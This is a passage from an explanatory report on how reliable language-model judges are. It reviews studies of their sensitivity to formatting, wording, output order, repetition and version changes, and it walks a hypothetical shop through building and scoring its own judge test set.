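Removing such a shortcut is difficult. RewardBench tries to stop longer responses from having an advantage, and as a result, always choosing the shorter response matches 59.7% of its labels. RM-Bench does better because it presents every pair at three levels of style, so style gives little indication of which response is correct.

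These sets test preference judging, but a set for direct comparison could have the same flaw. If its substantive differences are added sentences and its superficial ones are changes to a few words, a judge could score well just by comparing lengths.

### Formatting changes in RAND's tests

Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, concluded in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) that formatting changes disturb judges more than paraphrase does. Their open-source tool edits a set of responses and checks whether a judge gives the expected label. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick.

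The table shows how often the judges gave the expected label, averaged over the four models. Persuade contains student essays, which the judges graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to dangerous requests, and the judges mostly gave these responses a yes or no. The layout figure is the average for three edits: changing the blank lines between paragraphs, adding spaces within lines, and indenting lines.

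| Test | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, judged again | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changed | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrased | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct label | Not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Layout changes led to lower scores than paraphrase on Persuade and HarmBench, but to higher scores on FORTRESS. The scores count how often a judge matched the expected label, so they don't measure S. A judge that gave an essay and its edited version the same wrong grade would score zero, even though its verdict had not changed.

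The first row helps separate the two effects. On Persuade, the judges matched the expected grade less often on the original essays than on the reformatted ones, so nothing suggests the new layout caused the errors. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered agreement with the expected grade by about 13 points, and paraphrase did not lower it. On FORTRESS, layout changes lowered agreement by 5 points and paraphrase by 26. Only HarmBench clearly supports the conclusion about formatting.

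Each test used only 10 to 16 items. If a judge gets six of ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 26% to 88%, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. In Chen and colleagues' study, formatting changed only 2.9% of verdicts, but the researchers had set the cut-offs to keep verdicts stable. Dev and colleagues used the judges' own verdicts, on longer texts and partly on a six-point scale, where a small shift in judgement is enough to change the grade. Their results are a reason to test formatting on one's own material, but are too uncertain to show that formatting matters more than wording. In both studies, judges often failed to change their verdict when a substantive change should have led them to.

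Dev and colleagues also tested long records of AI agents at work. They edited 16 records so that the agent broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, caught 11 of the violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each. They edited another 16 records so that the agent followed the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 12 of these, and the other three judges accepted 15 each. These rates are much higher than an R of 0.319, probably because an agent breaking a rule is a bigger change than a missing "may". People had also corrected 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records by hand to make sure the violations were realistic.

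### The expected result depends on the criterion

RAND's tool applies the same list of edits to every judge and assumes that each edit should always have the same effect. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) points out that the right effect depends on what the judge is assessing.

| Edit | Criterion | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the formatting | Faithfulness to a source | Stay the same |
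| Change the formatting | Professionalism | Possibly change |
| Add relevant detail that was missing | Concision | Fall |
| Add relevant detail that was missing | Coverage | Rise |

The shop has the same issue with "Post it to our warehouse" and "Post it to our warehouse in Leeds", which differ substantively under its own criterion. If the criterion were only whether two answers contradict each other, the edit would be superficial, and a judge that changed its verdict because of it would be wrong.

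In SANE, an AI agent reads the judge's criterion and some examples, works out which abilities the judge needs, and writes edits, each with an expected effect. For a toxicity judge, it added a belittling remark with no swear words to a neutral text about a neighbourhood programme. The expected effect was that the toxicity score would not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with RAND's tool on judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. When they applied RAND's fixed edits to all five, the expected result didn't fit the criterion in 10 of the 35 combinations of edit and criterion. SANE found faults in all five judges, while RAND's tool found none in the professionalism and toxicity judges.

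They also used the faithfulness tests to rank 11 models as judges, and compared the rankings with how well each model identified unfaithful summaries in a human-labelled set. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE's tests and 0.100 for those from RAND's tool, which good and poor judges passed at similar rates. SANE had 165 valid tests in this comparison and RAND's tool had 55, which may account for some of SANE's advantage.

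Generating edits automatically is still unreliable. In SANE, 57% of potential test cases passed all the checks, compared with 61% for RAND's tool. Another model, GPT-5.2, did the checking, so it is unknown how many faulty cases got through. *MAWILE* (2026) addresses the same problem by specifying where each type of edit applies, how it should affect the verdict, and what checks it needs.

A well-written criterion helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, by keeping the response fixed and reversing the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from a Gemma model and 32.2% for responses from a Llama model. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty, but probably not enough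 to explain such low rates. The shop could run a similar check by telling its judge that amounts may differ by up to £1 and seeing whether its verdict on "£44.60" and "about £45" changes.

### One altered sentence in a document

In most of the tests so far, judges score one text at a time. Aksoy and colleagues' document test comes closer to direct comparison by having judges rate similarity from 0 to 100. Seven models read Wikipedia passages of up to 19 sentences, with one sentence altered by inserting "not", swapping "and" and "or", or replacing a name.

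All seven judges gave the lowest scores to negations and the highest to swaps of "and" and "or", with changed names in between, but the average gap between an and/or swap and a negation was 37 points for GPT-4o and only 5 or 6 for the three GPT-5.6 models. Even for a single sentence and its negation, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A score cut-off that works for one judge can therefore fail for another from the same company.

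Several features of the documents also affected the scores:

- **Length.** All the models gave higher scores to longer documents, where one altered sentence is a smaller share of the text.
- **Context.** Scores were usually higher when the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article, by up to 9.7 points. One likely reason is that the altered sentence then had nothing nearby to contradict.
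- **Position.** GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised a change more if it came early in the document, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points. For the other models the difference was about one point at most.

The wording of the prompt affected Gemma 4's scores more than context or position did. Its average score for documents with a negated sentence was 81 under the main prompt, which described what each range of scores meant. The average rose to 91 without those descriptions and fell to 64 under a scale that reserved the top level for "completely equivalent" texts. Even on that scale, Gemma put 75% of the documents with an and/or swap in the top level. Such a swap changes the meaning only in some contexts. "Shoes and bags" and "shoes or bags" can mean the same thing in a list of returnable items, but a rule that asks for "a receipt and the original box" is stricter than one that asks for either.

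As a control, the researchers had Gemma compare documents with themselves, and under these three prompts it gave a score of 100 more than 99% of the time. A score of 98 may therefore mean that Gemma noticed a change and considered it minor. The study gives information about sensitivity to changes, but it didn't include paraphrased documents, so it can't show whether harmless rewording would also have scored 98.

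The same control exposed a weakness in comparing claims by exact match. A fourth prompt had Gemma break each document into short statements of subject, relation and object, and a program counted exact matches. Identical documents scored only 58 on average, because Gemma extracted different statements each time. For example, it called a ship "the half-built sloop" in the first pass and "Stork" in the second. Documents with an altered sentence outscored identical ones of the same length about 40% of the time, which is close to chance. If the shop splits answers into claims, it needs a judge or an entailment model to match them, because with exact matching it would escalate almost everything.

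### Picking the odd one out

Similarity scores are hard to interpret partly because people don't agree on a scale either. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) avoided scales by giving experienced teachers three comments on the same piece of student work and asking which differed most in content. The comments averaged about 140 words and either analysed students' mathematical reasoning or gave feedback on essays. The teachers completed 1,098 of these tasks.

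The researchers then compared the teachers' choices with those of 36 automatic methods. They used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of choices have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap.

| Method | Mathematical reasoning | Essay feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each comment | 0.650 | 0.493 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.650 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's ada) | 0.650 | 0.482 |
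| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.541 | 0.374 |

On mathematical reasoning, word overlap and embeddings did no better than treating the three comments as equally likely. The judge did best on both tasks but was still far from the teachers' choices. It did much better when the teachers found the choice easy. On mathematical reasoning, GPT-4.1 picked the teachers' most common choice in 70.6% of easy cases and 44.1% of hard ones, compared with 33% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 did similarly, at 71.4% and 39.7%.

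The judges also seemed less sensitive to style than embedding models. When the researchers rewrote two very dissimilar comments more formally, similarity scores from five embedding models rose by 17% to 82%, while the two judges' scores changed by 5% or less. This example is a single pair of comments, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

Nam and colleagues recommend using judges to decide which cases people should look at first, not to replace expert review. Their best evidence is that GPT-4.1 found 87% of the comments teachers most often singled out in the mathematics data, though only 62% in the essay data. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

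When the shop has three outputs, it could use the same question and ask which is the odd one out, which worked better than asking for similarity scores. But the question forces a choice even when all three outputs mean the same thing. The answer can show which output to examine first, and the shop would still have to ask whether that output differs in substance.

### Deciding whether a claim changed

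In the test closest to the shop's task, from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered a question and then replied to a challenge such as "That's completely false". A judge, Llama 3.3 70B, read the whole conversation and decided whether the reply maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced the original claim.

A reply can sound like a correction while repeating the original claim. One model that had dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1989 replied, "You are right! The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. My apologies for the error." The judge labeled 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology as keeping the original claim.

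The judge agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. It matched the first expert's labels on 70.9% of 320 replies, with a kappa of 0.52. The second expert labelled 100 of those replies and matched the first on 69.0%, with a kappa of 0.54.

On a stricter measure, which counts only the replies where the two experts chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This is surprising, because replies that people agree on are usually easier to classify. There were only about 69 such replies, so the low figure may partly be due to chance. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", the match rate rose to 85.2%. The judge could usually tell whether a model had kept or dropped its claim, but not how much the model had revised it.

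The 85.2% figure is for a two-way verdict like the one the shop needs, but the merged labels behind it count a softened or qualified claim as unchanged. The shop's criterion treats a firmer promise or a new condition as substantive, so the shop would have to separate "maintained" from "modified", the distinction that gave both the judge and the experts the most trouble. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' judges noticed removed hedges less than any other substantive edit. To catch such changes, the shop could have a program flag any pair in which only one answer contains a word such as "may", "usually" or "if", and escalate those pairs even when the judge calls them the same.

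## When the verdict changes although the outputs do not

A judge can change its verdict even when nobody has edited the outputs. Suppose the shop's judge compares "Refunds usually take five days" with "Refunds take five days" and answers DIFFERENT on Monday but SAME on Tuesday. There are four possible causes, and each needs its own test because a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

| Possible cause | What to change in the test | What to hold fixed |
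|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between calls | Nothing (send the same request again) | Everything |
| Order of the outputs | Which output comes first | Instruction, verdict format and model |
| Wording or verdict format | The instruction or the form of the answer | Order and model |
| New judge model | The model | Instruction, verdict format and order |

Repeated calls are also the baseline for the other three tests. If the verdict changes on 4 of 100 pairs when the shop repeats a request, and on 10 of them when it swaps the order of the outputs, order accounts for roughly six of those 10 changes.

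### Repeating the same request

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent each request ten times to each of four judges at temperature 0. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, using two public sets of user prompts. The table gives the chance that two repeats of the same request produced different verdicts.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
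| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These averages combine many comparisons whose verdicts never changed with a few whose verdicts changed often. Gemini's verdict changed on only 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two repeats disagreed 39.6% of the time (0.125 × 0.396 ≈ 0.049). The other judges had similar disagreement rates, from 34% to 40%, on the comparisons where their verdicts changed. The judges differed mainly in how often a comparison's verdict changed in any of the repeats.

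Some apparent changes in verdict are only replies that a program can't read. In an early test, about 24% of Gemini's replies had no readable verdict because they reached the length limit first. Requiring a fixed output structure almost eliminated the problem. The shop should count unreadable replies separately and never give them a default verdict.

### Why published rates differ so much

Some judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts, but Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6%. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of pairs and the settings. Even on Yagubyan's closely matched pairs, the median flip rates were only 4% and 6%. The average was higher because verdicts on 28% of the pairs flipped more than 20% of the time.

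The main test also used a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the responses between repeats, so a judge that always chose the first response would seem to flip about half the time. Some of the 13.6% may therefore be an order effect.

The two studies count flips differently, but this makes the gap larger. Suppose eight of ten verdicts are SAME and two are DIFFERENT. Yagubyan's measure is the share of verdicts outside the majority, which is 20% here. Ayyagari's measure is the share of pairs of verdicts that disagree, which is 16 out of 45, or 36%.

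So a judge can look very stable on a mixed batch and still be unreliable on close pairs, such as "usually take five days" and "take five days". The shop should report repeat consistency separately for these pairs.

### Swapping the outputs

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the responses in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs that tests whether judges recognise which response follows an instruction. This changed 32.0% of verdicts for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 11.7% to 14.7% for four MiniMax models. More accurate judges were less affected. The figures include verdicts that would also have changed if the judge had been run again with the responses in the same order, though there were probably few of these at a temperature of 0.1.

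An unchanged overall winner doesn't rule out order effects. Ayyagari reversed the order of the responses in 80 pairs from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model. The same model won overall in both orders, and Claude Haiku's flip rate between repeats was nearly the same (2.86% and 2.89%). Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for these two models, but both results are totals, so individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions.

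The judges in these studies chose the better response, so the rates may not apply to judges deciding whether two responses are the same or different. The test is simpler for that question, because the answer should be the same in either order.

### Rewording the instruction

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Depending on the item, the judges decided whether a statement was correct, rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, chose the more relevant of two passages, or chose the better of two responses. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

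The researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged. They then calculated

wording effect = agreement across wordings − agreement on exact repeats

| Judge and task | Agreement on exact repeats | Agreement across wordings | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, correctness | 100.0% | 95.6% | −4.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, coherence | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, coherence | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 points |

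Haiku changed 20.8% of its coherence ratings when the wording changed, but only 0.2% on exact repeats, so nearly all the changes came from the wording. DeepSeek changed 38.4% when the wording changed, but also 33.0% on exact repeats, so its small wording effect is not evidence of stability. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%.

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on correctness, 4.5 on which response was better and 3.4 on relevance. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, so the researchers adjusted for this. After the adjustment, only the effects on coherence and correctness clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

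Much of the coherence effect came from the five-point scale. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the effect fell to 7.4 points. For a judge that answers SAME or DIFFERENT, a loss of 3 to 7 points is therefore a better estimate than 18. Even this range could be too high, because nobody independently checked that the paired instructions required the same judgement.

### How randomness hides a wording effect

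Suppose a judge at temperature 1 answers DIFFERENT 60% of the time under one instruction and 40% under another. Two calls with the same instruction agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and two calls with different instructions agree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so changing the wording lowers agreement by only 4 points. At temperature 0, the judge always gives its more probable verdict, so calls with the same instruction always agree and calls with different instructions never do. Changing the wording now lowers agreement by 100 points, although the judge's underlying probabilities are the same.

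Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found a milder version of this. They tested 40 items with 48 wordings, both orders and four calls for each combination, then broke down the total disagreement among calls by cause. The table shows three parts of that breakdown for Qwen3.6-27B, in percentage points.

| Source of disagreement | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
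|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| Wording | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Order | 5.5 | 17.8 |

Gemma4-31B changed in the same directions, but by less. Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but they may then depend more on how the question is asked.

Too few repeats can hide this change, because with only four calls per combination, chance differences between the samples look like a wording effect. Before Feng and colleagues corrected for this, the wording figure for Qwen was about 5.5 at both temperatures.

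### Asking for a score instead of a yes or no

The answer format also affects the verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly conflict, since 3 is the midpoint and the model's threshold for "similar" might be 4.

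The researchers altered parts of the internal activity of five open-weight models and measured how the verdicts changed. They found that components in the middle and later layers contribute to the judgement whether the model gives a rating or a yes-or-no answer, while separate components near the end turn that judgement into a number or a word. In one analysis of Gemma-3-12B, three of 17 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) served both formats, nine served only ratings and five only yes-or-no answers.

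This suggests that a model can form much the same graded judgement under both formats but become inconsistent when it converts that judgement into an answer. The explanation may not hold for the strongest commercial judges, because the largest of the five models tested had only 27 billion parameters. The method also recovered almost none of the judgement signal for Gemma-3-12B on two of the five tasks.

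A graded score keeps information that a yes or no discards. If a service reports token probabilities, the shop can calculate an expected rating:

expected rating = Σ *r* × P(*r*)

Here P(*r*) is the probability of rating *r*. If the judge assigns a probability of 55% to a difference rating of 3 and 45% to a rating of 4, the expected rating is 3.45, whereas a sampled rating would vary between 3 and 4 from run to run. The shop could then choose its own cut-off for escalation, though it would need a new one for each judge.

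The coherence results show that rewording can still shift a graded score. But most of those shifts were only one point, and if a cut-off determined the verdict, a one-point shift would change it only for pairs close to the cut-off.

### Replacing the judge

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals, and they distinguished three kinds of change.

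| Change | Effect on scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | All scores rise or fall, but the ranking stays the same | Adjust the scores or the cut-off |
| Reordering | Some items change places | Score everything again or keep the old judge |
| Collapse | Most items get the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly raised scores, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 gave weak proposals lower scores than Gemma 3 and strong ones higher scores, so comparing average scores misses most of the change. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although its written reasons were still specific to each proposal.

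Some reordering would have happened even without a new version, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. Zhang and Yang therefore scored every proposal twice with each version. Changing the version altered the top 30% of proposals more than repeating the scoring did, by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate either. Yang and colleagues compared a model with the next in its series 18 times. Only two comparisons showed a clear gain, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B.

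In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), all five changes of judge version shifted the average marks for student essays, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. One provider withdrew access to a model during the study, so users can't rely on keeping an old judge.

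Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before switching judges. They check first for collapse, then for whether the order of the items changes more than it does when the same judge is rerun, and finally for a shift. The shop could keep a set of labelled pairs and run both the old and new judges on it twice. If the new judge answered SAME for almost every pair, that would be the equivalent of a collapse.

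### Estimating the reliability of one verdict

Average rates don't show which verdicts to doubt. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for each item that needs no human labels. It uses the probabilities that several judges give to their verdicts, under the original prompt and, where available, with the order swapped or the instructions changed. The score combines three signals:

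- *U* is high when the panel as a whole is close to evenly split.
- *C* is high when individual judges are unsure or depart from what the other judges' answers predict.
- *S* is high when a change of order or instructions would move the probabilities a lot.

The method converts each signal to a percentile *z* among unlabelled items and calculates

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*_U)(1 − *z*_C)(1 − *z*_S)]^(1/3)

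An item with percentiles of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 gets a risk score of 1 − (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5)^(1/3), or about 0.73. The score ranks items by risk and is not the probability of an error.

*S* applies the typical effect of each prompt change to the item's estimated probability, rather than counting how often the verdict on that item changed. The effect is largest when the probability is near 50%. A change that raises a probability of 50% to 62% would raise one of 95% only to 97%.

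On pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk. With the best simpler measure of uncertainty, the error rate was 22.2%. Across five benchmarks, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong majorities was 0.004 to 0.029 higher than that of the best simpler measure.

Prompt changes may account for some of that gain. On the two benchmarks with the smallest gains, Ba and colleagues had only one verdict per judge and item, so *S* could not have contributed. The gains were larger on the other three, but two had test sets of only 83 and 40 items. As a first check, the shop could swap the order of the outputs in a pair and reword the instruction, which would be easier than fitting this model.

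### What repetition can and cannot average out

Repeated calls show which verdict the judge favours. If a judge answers DIFFERENT 80% of the time on some pair and its calls vary independently, the majority verdict of five calls will be DIFFERENT 94% of the time. Taking the majority therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 6% if DIFFERENT is correct, but raises it from 80% to 94% if SAME is correct.

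Pairs with unstable verdicts also need many calls to the judge. In Yagubyan's data, 11 calls were enough on average for the majority verdict to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the pairs, even the majority of 15 calls matched it only 90% of the time. The 50-call majority is the judge's own usual verdict, which can be wrong.

Yang and colleagues found that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on repeated calls. The correlation between errors on LLMBar was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. But this judge was wrong more than half the time, so a majority of five would have lowered its accuracy to about 43% if its errors had been independent. Sunkavalli likewise found that averaging repeated marks made them more consistent, but still less accurate than a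 second human marker's.

Repeating a request can't remove an order or wording effect, because every call contains the same order and wording. The shop has to vary them. Feng and colleagues did this with groups of four calls, one for each combination of two wordings and two orders. At temperature 0, 39% of Qwen's groups split two against two, compared with 19% at temperature 1. Across five sets of temperature-0 data, there were 929 such splits, and in 905 of them all four calls chose whichever response came first. Repeating only one order would have produced a unanimous verdict in those 905 cases. If the shop's judge answers SAME in one order and DIFFERENT in the other, the shop should record the pair as UNCLEAR.

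## Testing a judge on your own outputs

Published error rates vary so much with the judge, the prompt and the kind of difference that the shop can't simply borrow one. Suppose it is about to replace its assistant with a new version. It has run both versions on 5,000 past questions about returns, and wants a judge to pick out the pairs of answers that staff should read. It can test the judge in six steps:

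1. Draw pairs at random from the 5,000.
2. Add pairs with deliberate edits, some substantive and some superficial.
3. Have people label every pair by the judge's own criterion, without seeing its verdicts.
4. Put pairs that people dispute in a class of their own.
5. Run the judge exactly as it will run in use.
6. Report the share of substantive differences it missed and the share of superficial ones it escalated, each with an interval.

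The shop's figures below are invented.

### Real pairs contain few substantive differences

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that researchers commonly compare a judge with experts on a convenience sample whose size they don't justify. The shop's convenience sample might be the pairs staff happen to remember, which would include too many glaring mistakes. A random sample avoids this problem but contains few substantive differences. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts checked 1,161 real peer reviews against the papers under review and found only 20 factual errors by reviewers (1.7%).

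Suppose 4% of the shop's pairs differ in substance and the judge's capture rate (the share of substantive differences it escalates) is about 90%. The table shows how many random pairs people would have to label to measure the capture rate.

| Substantive pairs | Escalated | 95% interval for the capture rate | Random pairs to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 500 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 1,250 |
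| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 5,000 |

For the last row, people would have to label all 5,000 pairs, and the shop would no longer need a judge.

These are Wilson intervals. If *p* is the observed share among *n* pairs and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends this formula for yes-or-no results on 15 to 100 items, after simulating many alternatives. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, for fewer than 100 items because they tend to be too narrow.

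### Edited pairs are too clean

Planting differences takes less work, but planted differences don't resemble real ones closely enough to replace them. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 83.7% of model-written faulty programs for students' work. However, 68% of the model-written programs had a wrong condition or boundary value, while 28.3% of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories. Planted errors can therefore look realistic individually even when the set as a whole is less varied than real errors.

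The *HalluPeer* detector, which was trained on reviews with planted errors, was much less precise on real reviews. In a test on reviews with planted errors from a second conference, 87% of the reviews it flagged contained an error. On real reviews from that conference, it caught all 20 errors but also flagged 252 correct reviews, so only 7% of its flags were right. Most of this drop is due to errors being much rarer in the real reviews than in the synthetic ones, about half of which contained an error. But the detector also flagged a larger share of the correct reviews, 22.1% in the real set compared with roughly 13% in the synthetic set.

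Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe a compromise in which researchers collect a model's genuine errors under conditions that make them likely, such as withholding a document it needs. The shop could give the new assistant last year's returns policy and collect the answers that change. These differences would come from the assistant's own answers, but too many of them would involve outdated rules.

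The shop can also make its edits in real pairs of answers. If two answers agree but use different words, changing "delivery" to "purchase" in one of them adds a substantive difference to the natural differences in wording. The shop can then make a superficial edit of about the same length in a second copy of the pair, so that the judge can't use length to tell the two kinds of edit apart.

### Checking the edits before using them

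A fault in the edits can look like a weakness in the judge. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a judge that preferred the correct answer to a wrong one in 96% of English items but only 64% of Turkish ones. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and again in a controlled experiment. Ballı then read the items and found that a five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts had also cut the wrong Turkish answers to a few words. The gap disappeared when the limit was corrected.

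For edits made by fixed rules, a program can catch some faults. Ballı had a script change a number in each of 50 sentences but silently skip some of them, and a string comparison found all 20 skipped edits. When a model writes the edits, there is no fixed expected text to compare them with, so Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each combination of model, language and prompt. To have a probability *C* of seeing at least one faulty item when a share *p* is faulty, one must read

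*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item, you need to read 13 items if 30% are faulty and 44 if 10% are. Reading 20 items is therefore enough to find a common fault but could miss a rare one.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) also checked that each edit changed the answer to the question and left no trace of the original claim. Of its 300 edits, 25 failed at least one of five checks. The shop needs to check for traces of the original claim too, because an answer that gives the return period twice will contradict itself if only one mention changes.

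### Labelling without the judge's verdict

Three people label each pair DIFFERENT, SAME or UNCLEAR under the shop's written criterion. They see the two answers in random order and don't know the judge's verdict or whether anyone has edited the pair.

The human audit in *SciIntBench* (2026) followed a similar plan. Three people used the judges' rubric to label 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five kinds of prompt. Reporting agreement separately for each kind showed that people and judges both did worst on covert prompts, which an overall agreement figure would have hidden.

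The same audit shows why a test needs a rule for missing verdicts. Among usable verdicts, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human majority 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.5 90.8%, but Opus returned a usable verdict on only 973 of the 997 cases. If its missing verdicts counted as errors, its agreement would fall to 89.3% and GPT-5.5 would be ahead. The shop should decide before the test to escalate any case with an unreadable or UNCLEAR verdict.

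Guerdan and colleagues distinguish labellers' lapses of attention from real differences in interpretation, so the shop could ask the labellers to reread a pair before recording it as disputed. If they still disagree, or agree on UNCLEAR, the pair stays out of both error rates, and the shop reports the judge's verdicts on such pairs separately. Forcing a majority label on these pairs could favour the wrong judge, as explained earlier.

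### When the label asks a different question

A test can count a judge's correct verdict as a mistake if its labels cover fewer kinds of error than the judge is asked to find. Selvam and Ghosh altered one claim in a set of source passages, had models answer questions from the altered passages, and had judges check the answers against the originals. In one passage, they changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Each answer's label recorded only whether the answer repeated the altered claim, but the judges had to flag any factual error. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the altered claim, the flag counted as a false alarm, even if the answer contained another factual error.

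A reviewer examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no confirmed false alarms among them. In 22 cases the answer contained a different but real error. In two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear. For example, one answer avoided the altered claim about the SEC, the US financial regulator, but credited the SEC with the effects of an accounting rule that the source attributed to another body.

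The evidence is limited because one person reviewed a targeted sample. Even in a random sample, finding none in 25 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 12%. Still, the effect on the scores could be large. Under the labels, 1,139 flags were correct and 209 were false alarms, a precision of 84.5%. If all 209 were genuine errors and the other labels were right, precision would be 100%.

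The shop would make this mistake if it turned one answer into a bulleted list and recorded the pair as SAME, even though the two answers already differed on who pays for postage. A judge that answered DIFFERENT would be right, but the test would count that as a spurious escalation. People should therefore label each pair by answering the judge's question about the two full answers, whatever edit the shop intended.

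A mismatch between scales can have the same effect. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) told judges to score proofs 0, 1, 6 or 7, with 6 as the pass mark. In 45 cases, three judges all passed a proof that people had failed. In 32 of these cases, the human grade was 4 or 5, which the judges could not give.

After the test, someone should review the disagreements together with a sample of the agreements, without knowing which are which. Correcting labels only where the judge disagreed can only raise the judge's score. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer also checked 23 flags that the labels counted as correct and found that two were wrong. Another model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer. When Grayzel had a stronger model blindly regrade 40 cases where judges and people disagreed, it agreed with the judges 18 times and with people 22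 times.

### Calculating the two error rates

Suppose people label 300 random pairs and find 12 that differ in substance, 276 that don't and 12 that are disputed. The judge escalates all 12 substantive pairs and 14 of the superficial ones, so its accuracy on the undisputed pairs is 95.1%. A judge that never escalated anything would score higher, at 95.8%, so testing a judge requires measuring both the share of substantive pairs it misses and the share of superficial pairs it escalates.

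Catching 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true capture rate is *c* and the pairs are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is *c*ⁿ. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of *c* that makes this chance 2.5%:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*)

If the judge catches all 12 of 12 pairs, the result supports only a capture rate above 73.5%. To support a rate above 95%, the judge would have to catch 72 out of 72.

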